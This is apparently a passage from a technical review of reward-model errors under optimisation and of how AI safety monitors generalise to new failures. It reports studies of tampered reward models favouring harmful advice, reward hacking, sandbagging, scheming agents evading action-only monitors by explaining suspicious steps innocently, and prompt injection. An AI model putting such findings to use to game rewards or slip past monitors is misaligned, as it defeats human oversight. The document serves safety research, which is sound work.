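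Rui Yang and colleagues had proposed a related method in 2024, in which the language model continues training to generate text while it learns to score. The model keeps its original output layer alongside the new linear head. Both use the same hidden representations, so training on text generation discourages changes that would make those representations useful only for scoring. Yang and colleagues reported better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. This is consistent with the poor results of implicit reward models on paraphrases, because the score still comes from the linear head and not from the token probabilities. But like anchoring, the method can only preserve what the language model already represents, and it doesn't show which standard the labels on a new dataset follow.

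### When good generalisation spreads an error

All of these remedies aim to make a reward model apply what it has learned more widely, which makes things worse if what it has learned is wrong. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on 1,000 pairs of responses to requests for advice, all from a single domain, either medicine or finance. Each pair contained a sound response and a plausible but harmful one, and the label always favoured the harmful one.

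The test set contained about 100 new pairs in each of eight domains, written by a different language model so that the reward model could not rely on one writer's style. Before the extra training, the reward model never scored the harmful response higher. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other domains, which included law, home repairs and computer security. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97.3%. The weakest transfer was from medicine to relationship advice, at 55%.

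As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The resulting model scored the harmful response higher in 9.5% of the test pairs. That is far below 86%, so the harmful labels caused most of the reversal. But it is still well above zero, even though politeness has nothing to do with whether advice is safe.

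The reversal spread much less to questions that did not ask for specialist advice. On response pairs for eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medical version favoured the harmful response 17% of the time and the financial version 37%. On the question about historical figures, neither version did so more than 3% of the time.

The formula for explicit reward models may partly explain why the error spreads. If the difference between harmful and sound advice points in a similar direction in the representations for medicine and for law, then a training step that raises the score of harmful medical advice relative to sound advice does the same for legal advice. This explanation is incomplete because the formula assumes fixed representations, and Puri and Prakash found that the representations moved while the linear head barely changed. The angle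 between the representations of sound and harmful responses shrank from 27.6° to 3.5°. It shrank almost as much in the politeness control, to 4.0°, so the shrinking alone did not reverse the preference. The harmful responses also ended up better aligned with the head, but only with harmful labels.

Training the underlying language model on the same pairs with DPO had a weaker effect. Before training, the model assigned the harmful response a higher length-adjusted probability in 24.8% of test pairs. This rose to 66.8% with the medical data and 71.2% with the financial data. The result fits the finding that scores based on token probabilities generalise less well to new wording, although the two measurements are not quite comparable.

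Every label in this experiment was wrong in the same way, whereas ordinary annotation errors are rarer and less systematic. The experiment is closer to a case where a developer downloads a reward model that someone else has tampered with, or trains one on labels from a consistently biased source. A standard benchmark might not reveal the problem. On RewardBench 2, a collection of tests for reward models, the medical version's overall score fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, and it still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen model in the same series. Its safety score fell from 96.3 to 85.3. Anyone who had the original scores would notice that drop, but a score of 85.3 alone does not suggest that a reward model favours harmful advice in most cases.

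### What pairwise accuracy does not measure

Pairwise accuracy records only which of two scores is higher. In the politeness control, the sound response still scored higher in about 90% of pairs, but the average gap between the scores fell from 37 points to 3. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a reward model whose gaps have mostly disappeared can train a language model quite differently even if its accuracy has hardly changed. Accuracy is also unaffected by the arbitrary offset shared by all scores for the same prompt.

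Pairwise accuracy is also a poor guide to how often a reward model picks the best of several responses. To pick the best of four, the model has to get three comparisons right. If the errors were independent, an accuracy of 70% per pair would give $0.7^3$, or 34%. The Skywork model did better, with 49% on RMGAP, because its errors tend to fall on the same responses, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

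Perfect agreement with the labels is not always the right target either. The Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels still disagreed with 27% of the labels on new pairs from that dataset. Some of these disagreements are the reward model's mistakes, and others are on pairs where two careful annotators would also disagree. Accuracy doesn't separate the two, so an improvement from 73% to 76% could mean that the model judges responses better or that it imitates one group of annotators more closely. Datasets with several independent labels on each pair would help distinguish these explanations, but they are more expensive to collect.

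Finally, a benchmark's pairs are fixed in advance, so they may not include the responses a language model later learns to produce to exploit the reward model's errors (reward hacking).

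## What optimisation against a reward model does to its errors

On a fixed test set, an error counts the same whether the reward model overrates or underrates a response. Selecting or training for high scores makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, and may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

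### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model itself does not change. It generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Let $u$ be the probability that a fresh response scores lower than a given one, and assume there are no ties. For a random response, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A response at rank $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ responses could be the winner, so the density of the winner's rank is

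$$n\,u^{n-1} \le n$$

Selecting the response that the reward model rates highest out of $n$ samples makes any given response at most $n$ times as likely as it was before selection. If the reward model makes a serious error on a share $\varepsilon$ of the original responses, the share among selected ones is therefore at most $n\varepsilon$. When the reward model rates these misjudged responses above all others, the exact share is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the probability that at least one of them is among the $n$ samples.

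Let $u$ be the fraction of responses that a reward model scores below a given response. Suppose the response's true quality equals $u$, except that the top-scoring 1 in 1,000 responses are worthless and have quality 0. The model then ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. If we sample $n$ responses and select the one it scores highest, the average quality of the selected response is $\frac{n}{n+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

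| Candidates | Chance of selecting a worthless response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at 31 candidates, and with 1,000 it is lower than for a random response.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a general version. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality of responses at rank $u$, then best-of-$n$ has average quality

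$$V(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

and $V$ can fall as $n$ grows only if $q$ falls somewhere. The result depends mainly on the top $1/n$ of responses, so a test with 32 candidates reveals almost nothing about an error confined to the top 0.1%.

They then examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing programs. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when selecting from two responses and was 5.9 points lower when selecting from 32. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, selection reduced accuracy from the start, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

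An unfamiliar input format can cause the same problem. When Gui and colleagues gave a Tulu reward model mathematics questions with their answers, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and did not fall significantly by 256. When they gave it only the answers, accuracy peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6.0 points. Accuracy did not fall significantly when they blanked out the question but kept the usual chat format, so the missing question alone does not explain the failure.

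They also chose a limit on $n$ using half of the labelled data and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy and their measure of the top-scoring responses predicted about equally well where a limit would help.

### The penalty on divergence

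Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on the density ratio, hence the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$. For one prompt, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio. The solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 1. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. If the slanted answer scores 1, the neutral one scores 2 and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model is neutral 23% of the time. Scores of 0 and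 3 would raise that to 69%. The penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, and exaggerating the scores to overcome it also gives the reward model's errors more influence.

Because the divergence is an average, large relative changes in the probability of rare responses add little to it. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% multiplies its probability by 10,000 but adds only 0.08 to the divergence. By comparison, best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates.

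### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Whether this leniency matters depends on how large the rare errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$ as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution for which this probability falls like $t^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed.

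Their first theorem is that if scores are heavy-tailed under the original model, some other model has an average score as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. Each of these responses scores more than $t$, so the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. If $\bar F(t)$ was the original probability of a score above $t$, the divergence is approximately

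$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\ln \bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ rises. With the exponential tail $e^{-t}$, the divergence settles near $c$. In the table, $c = 10$, and the average score rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the exponential one, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Divergence, tail $t^{-3}$ | Divergence, tail $e^{-t}$ |
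|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If true value is light-tailed, a second theorem limits how much its average can change at a given divergence, and this limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So when errors make the scores heavy-tailed, the average score can grow without bound while average true value stays where it was for the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people target it. The theorems show that such models exist and score well, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely grow together under a fixed penalty, and they expect more trouble when developers cap the divergence.

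The result is very different if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other. The factor $e^{U/\beta}$ then splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, and the second has no effect on the average of $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V e^{V/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{V/\beta}]}$$

The average true value $V$ rises as the penalty weakens, and it rises without limit if $V$ is unbounded above. For example, let $V$ and the error $X$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the average score rises by 10, of which 2 is true value. Four fifths of the apparent gain is error, but weakening the penalty still improves the model. The argument requires the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ to be finite. This holds for normal distributions at every $\beta$, but fails for distributions with exponential tails once $\beta$ is small enough.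 There is then no best model, because the objective has no upper limit.

Best-of-$n$ follows a similar pattern. Gui and colleagues proved that, with independent errors and bounded true quality, the average quality of the selected response approaches the maximum as $n$ grows if errors are normal, levels off below it if their tails are exponential, and eventually returns to that of a random response if their tails follow a power law.

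The assumption that errors are independent of response quality is doubtful. If errors vary more among poor responses than among good ones, the highest scores go mostly to poor responses, even when every error is normally distributed. Gui and colleagues simulated this case. In four of six settings, the quality of the selected response had fallen significantly by the time there were 512 candidates, and in the worst setting it ended lower than if the response had been picked at random. One of the reward models that failed had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a true value between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the responses above it approaches 1 (their paper gives 0), even though true value has no upper limit.

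### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The distributions looked approximately normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which was ambiguous.

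Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score too highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35 from the original model. Picking the best of about 1.7 million responses would produce the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

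The reward models may be unsafe to optimise despite these measurements. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true value explains this, since their theorem rules out such a decline when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The results of Gui and colleagues fit that explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter Starling model was among those that made program selection worse from the start.

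### Stronger limits on selection and training

A penalty that responds more to large density ratios makes it harder to reach high scores while incurring only a small penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio instead of the average of its logarithm. In the table's heavy-tailed example, it is 11.5 at the lower threshold and 18.4 at the higher one, so the penalty is larger for pursuing rarer responses. They prove that a fixed Rényi divergence limits the gain in score for a range of tails, including some heavy ones. The theorem does not guarantee any gain in true value.

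They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for true quality. Because the small model's scores looked light-tailed, they made them heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. With the KL penalty, the larger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and then levelled off. The transformation keeps the responses in the same order, so it would not have affected best-of-$n$. By the same reasoning, capping scores can restrain reinforcement learning but does not stop best-of-$n$ from selecting an overrated response.

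For selection, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the best number of candidates depends on coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's responses, with scores between 0 and 1. Selection multiplies the mean squared error by at most $n$, so the average error on selected responses is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. Up to constant factors, and once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall from an ideal model is at most

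$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where $C$ is the ideal model's average density ratio to the original one. The first term reflects the risk that no candidate is good. This risk soon becomes small if good responses are common: by a formula that Hanneke and colleagues give, about 46 candidates include a good response with 99% probability when one response in ten is good. Further candidates then mainly add exposure to the reward model's errors.

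With the best choice of $n$, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms, and Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ can do no better in the worst case. Their alternative accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. The bound on this method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which is the best any method can guarantee. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller would shrink this bound about 1,000-fold, compared with about 100-fold for best-of-$n$. The bound doesn't worsen with more candidates, but the ideal threshold depends on quantities that developers don't know.

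The alternative's measured advantage over best-of-$n$ was largest with the weakest reward model. In one test, Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored its responses. Choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single response, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-$n$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison favours the alternative because Huang, Block and colleagues reported its results at its best setting.

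In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose between bold and cautious selection for each prompt, based on the distribution of the candidates' scores. They call scores heavy-tailed when many candidates score near the maximum, which is not what Kwa and colleagues mean by the term. The method needs no labels, but scores alone may poorly predict where selection does harm. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores predicted this harm worse than chance, although they did not test Best-of-Tails.

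### Training a reward model that is harder to exploit

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that weaker optimisation does not correct an unreliable score. Averaging several reward models can improve the score by reducing the errors peculiar to each model, but it does not reduce the errors they share.

Another approach is to train a single reward model on two kinds of label. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) adds a second head, which predicts ratings of several attributes, to the same hidden representation as the usual linear preference head. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings. The hope is that a representation that must also predict the attributes leaves fewer shortcuts for the preference head. The experiments used prompts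 from a different source than the reward model's training data, and tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ with up to 405 candidates. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true quality. With reward models of 2 billion parameters, training the heads together improved these scores under both kinds of optimisation, even when only the preference head was used. The earlier method of continuing to train on text generation helped in reinforcement learning, but quality fell as best-of-$n$ drew more candidates. With reward models of 7 billion parameters, the baselines showed no clear overoptimisation, though joint training still did better.

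The supporting theorem does little to explain why. It gives a lower bound of $c\,r - \epsilon$ on a response's average attribute score, where $r is the response's preference score and $c$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. Since the theorem assumes bounded representations, any two linear heads satisfy such a bound if $\epsilon$ is large enough, and the paper does not show that $\epsilon$ is small. The experiments are better evidence, but they measure agreement with another reward model rather than with human judgement.

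Correcting one known bias can also push optimisation towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened responses as intended but redirected optimisation towards other features that correlate with reward. It recommends testing any correction on responses produced by optimising at least two language models, and tracking changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

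## How safety monitors carry over to new kinds of failure

A monitor's inputs change even when nobody is optimising against it. Users make requests that the developers did not foresee, agents produce traces in new formats, and developers update the monitored model. The monitor's accuracy on these new inputs depends on what it learned to detect. For example, if every unsafe training example is a blunt command and every safe one is a polite question, a monitor can classify them all correctly by detecting blunt commands, without learning anything about harm.

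### A favourable case: high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. At first, particular words revealed an example's class, so the researchers had GPT-4o invent varied situations and then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "trivial".

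The test data came from six outside datasets, five of them made up of real text such as medical notes and hostile prompts. The abstract of a workshop talk on the study gives a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unsafe input gets a higher score ($S^+$) than a random safe one ($S^-$), with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

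Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so the probes were tested on new text but against the same standard of judgement. The test data also had few borderline cases, because the researchers discarded conversations whose stakes GPT-4o rated near the middle of the scale. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes further.

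At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor flagged 55%, so both missed a large share. The probe used about a millionth as much compute.

### How AUROC can hide low recall

AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, while recall at a low false positive rate depends on how the unsafe inputs compare with the few highest-scoring safe ones. Suppose 5% of safe inputs score above every unsafe input and the other 95% score below. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that flags only 1% of safe inputs misses every unsafe one. Another monitor could have the same AUROC and a recall of about 90% at that false positive rate if 90% of unsafe inputs score above every safe one and the rest have the same score distribution as safe inputs.

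In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicted from an agent's activations whether it would carry out instructions an attacker had hidden in tool results. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to cause false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the limit. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A limit per case therefore requires a much higher threshold than a limit per attempt.

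The thresholds also carried over badly. Two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases. AUROC cannot reveal this failure because it does not depend on a threshold. Results were better on high-stakes conversations, where a monitor that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at its 5% threshold.

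### Harm, or features that accompany it

Probes do much worse when the safe and unsafe training examples differ in style. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. One probe caught none of the harmful requests in HarmBench but flagged 10% of the harmless ones in another collection, so it did worse than random guessing.

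To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o reworded them to remove the typical phrasing, the probes accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

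A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, so the probes could fit the training data by learning little more than these surface cues. McKenzie and colleagues had removed many such cues from their data, which may partly explain why their probes carried over better.

Success on new topics is weak evidence that a monitor generalises if the same cue still reveals the failures. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one kind of fact detected lies about two other kinds with an AUROC of 1.000. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned that template.

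Sometimes the text reveals the behaviour, for instance when a system prompt tells the model to underperform. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing such passages lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points for probes that detect sandbagging, sycophancy or bias. The paper also tested probes on models trained to behave in these ways without ever mentioning it. For sandbagging, AUROC on these models was 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 when the probe had access to the revealing text.

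### Predicting an action before it happens

To stop an agent in time, a monitor has to recognise a harmful action before the agent takes it. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for doing this.

One monitor used the direction in activation space that perfectly separates a Qwen coding model from a fine-tuned version of it. But the monitor's score did not cross the alarm threshold in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text.

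In the next test, the researchers wrote unsafe openings for a Llama model's responses and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each opening. The probes identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another showed no gain in five of six combinations.

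The remaining method measured emotion concepts in a Gemma model's activations during a scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail. Two versions of the scenario began with the same text, and the activations were indistinguishable until the texts diverged, so no probe could have told the versions apart before then.

Probes do better when they only have to recognise the situation an agent is in. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an agent has encountered injected instructions, not whether it will obey them. Probes trained only in English worked well in Chinese, and vice versa. When a language model kept rewriting the injected text until the agent obeyed it, the probes' AUROC was still 0.999 for one agent and 0.992 for another. The probes did less well on outside benchmarks, though larger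 training sets narrowed the gap.

If probes mostly respond to the text, a monitor may not need the activations from the run it is judging. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small add-on networks trained to predict whether a hint or injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, and others used activations from the same model processing an altered transcript. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models.

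| What the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations from the original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| Activations from the same text in a different chat format | 0.95–0.97 |
| Activations from a paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| A question to the model, with no monitor training | 0.64–0.80 |

Training the monitor improved AUROC far more than access to the original activations, which added at most 0.014 over the best alternative. That advantage was larger on examples where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. All these comparisons used the monitored model itself to process the text, so a separate guard model might do worse.

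When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain a more general signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that deception probes carried over much better when they used only a few principal components, which are the main directions in which activations vary across the training data. The experiments tested probes for a Llama model on three deception datasets not used to train them. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well as ones trained on the new datasets. The right components are hard to choose, because they can't be identified by how well each one separates honest from deceptive text, in either the old data or the new. Using a language model to rate each component from the examples that activated it most strongly recovered part of the set without any data from the new domain.

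### How far synthetic examples reach

Developers often have no real examples of the failure they want to catch, so they ask a language model to write some. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many examples probes need for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The study fitted this curve to the AUROC after $n$ training examples:

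$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the probe approaches, $k$ sets the steepness, and $m$ is the number of examples needed to reach half of the total gain. The median $m$ was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions.

Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. Failures to follow instructions, for example, include unjustified refusals and contradictions of a document the user supplied. Probes learned all three concepts at about the same speed within a single kind, but the concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others.

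| Concept | Examples of one kind for half the gain | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic text | AUROC on other kinds, real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 11 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

High-stakes situations, for which McKenzie and colleagues reported their favourable result, are therefore the easiest of the three concepts to generalise. The results also show that synthetic text makes transfer look better than it is. A developer can still train on one kind of synthetic example and test on the others to find out which concepts need many kinds.

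Synthetic data is usually also off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not write it. A model's activations may differ between reading someone else's lie and telling its own. Nathalie Kirch and colleagues, whose work Checkervarty summarises, found that the effect of how training responses were generated varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by intent rather than by anything visible in the text. They also concluded that closing a gap between domains may take much more varied training data.

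More computation in a monitor can help it recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test included disguises absent from training and prompts that people had written to attack other classifiers. Retraining only the last layer of the largest model worked about as well as training a separate model that uses a quarter as much computation to run as the largest. The best probes performed between separate models that use 2% and 9% as much computation as the largest. On held-out data like the training set, the partly retrained models had a higher loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. A developer who chose a monitor by that loss would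 have underrated the partly retrained models.

### Prompted monitors tuned on synthetic traces

Developers can tune a prompted monitor by changing its prompt. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals while appearing cooperative. They used two procedures to have language models write 2,000 synthetic traces, half of which contained scheming. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 traces of agents working in functioning software environments. In half of these, the agent had secret instructions to do something harmful, such as disabling a log, and an automatic check confirmed that it had succeeded. The monitors received the agent's actions but not its private reasoning.

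The researchers scored monitors only on their performance at false positive rates below 20%, on a scale where guessing gets 0.1 and perfect detection gets 1. They tried 15 prompts with three language models, and the combinations that did best on the two sets of synthetic traces scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the test. Further rewriting of the prompts, by hand or automatically, significantly improved the monitor in only one case and sometimes made it worse. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, did not significantly improve on its best prompt either.

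A monitor tuned on 1,000 traces from the test environments scored 0.81, so unrealistic training data does not fully explain the plateau. A monitor that receives only actions may be unable to avoid some of the remaining errors. Agents also escaped detection by openly reporting a suspicious action and giving an innocent explanation for it. The test left out the roughly 49% of sabotage attempts that failed, and all the agents were following instructions to cause harm. An agent that schemed without being told to might leave different traces.

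### New harms and new formats

Guard models can miss a new kind of harm because their categories do not include it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a small Llama Guard model on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Many told the target model to ignore its previous instructions and play a role. The guard model labelled essentially all the jailbreaks safe and scored an F1 of 0. These labels were correct under its own policy, because none of its 14 categories covers such prompts.

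In the same tests, a classifier built for prompt injection scored an F1 of 0.721 on one collection of jailbreaks and 0.004 on a collection from another source. The classifier was tested on the right category of attack, but it failed because the examples had changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that every guard model it tested was less accurate on novel attacks than on published ones, and the gap was 6.5 percentage points for the most robust model.

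Prompted monitors are the easiest to extend to a new harm, because the developer can describe it in the instructions. Some guard models also accept a written policy. A probe cannot take written instructions, so it needs new labelled examples. A few dozen may be enough if the new harm resembles the high-stakes situations in Checkervarty's tests, but not if it takes many dissimilar forms.

Format can matter even when the harm stays the same. A request to leak customer data may appear as a chat message, as one tool call in a long trace, or in a message between two agents. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several of five formats: prompt, response, conversation, agent trace and multi-agent trace. Besides the usual classification loss, training rewarded similar internal representations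 for different versions of the same case. It also penalised gaps between the model's confidence on one version and the average probability it gave the correct label on the others, with a larger penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

Training on the UniGuard data raised F1 by 56.6 points on a benchmark of agent traces in an unfamiliar log format, and by 60.5 and 18.3 points on two benchmarks with new written policies. The two largest gains were possible only because the original model did very badly, with an F1 below 44 on the agent traces and below 40 on one of the policy benchmarks. Performance on ordinary prompts and responses fell by 0.35 points on average. Guard models built for a single format carried over less well. For example, one built for policy violations did well on its own benchmark but failed on agent traces. Because the UniGuard training data included agent traces,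 these results show transfer to a new log format and new policies, but they don't show whether a monitor trained only on chat would work on agent traces.

### When the monitored model changes

Updating the monitored model affects a probe more directly than it affects a guard model or prompted monitor. Guard models and prompted monitors process text, so an update can change the text they receive but not how they score a given text. A probe's weights correspond to particular directions in the model's activations, and an update can move those directions.

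In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, froze the probes, and tested them again after the models were updated. The updates included quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. They also included LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less memory and compute by training only small additions to the weights, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

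| Update | Share of tests where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Share where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | 0.8%–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How much a probe degraded depended heavily on what it was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect private information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Small changes in AUROC again coincided with larger losses in recall. For high-stakes probes, median AUROC fell by 0.014, while median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

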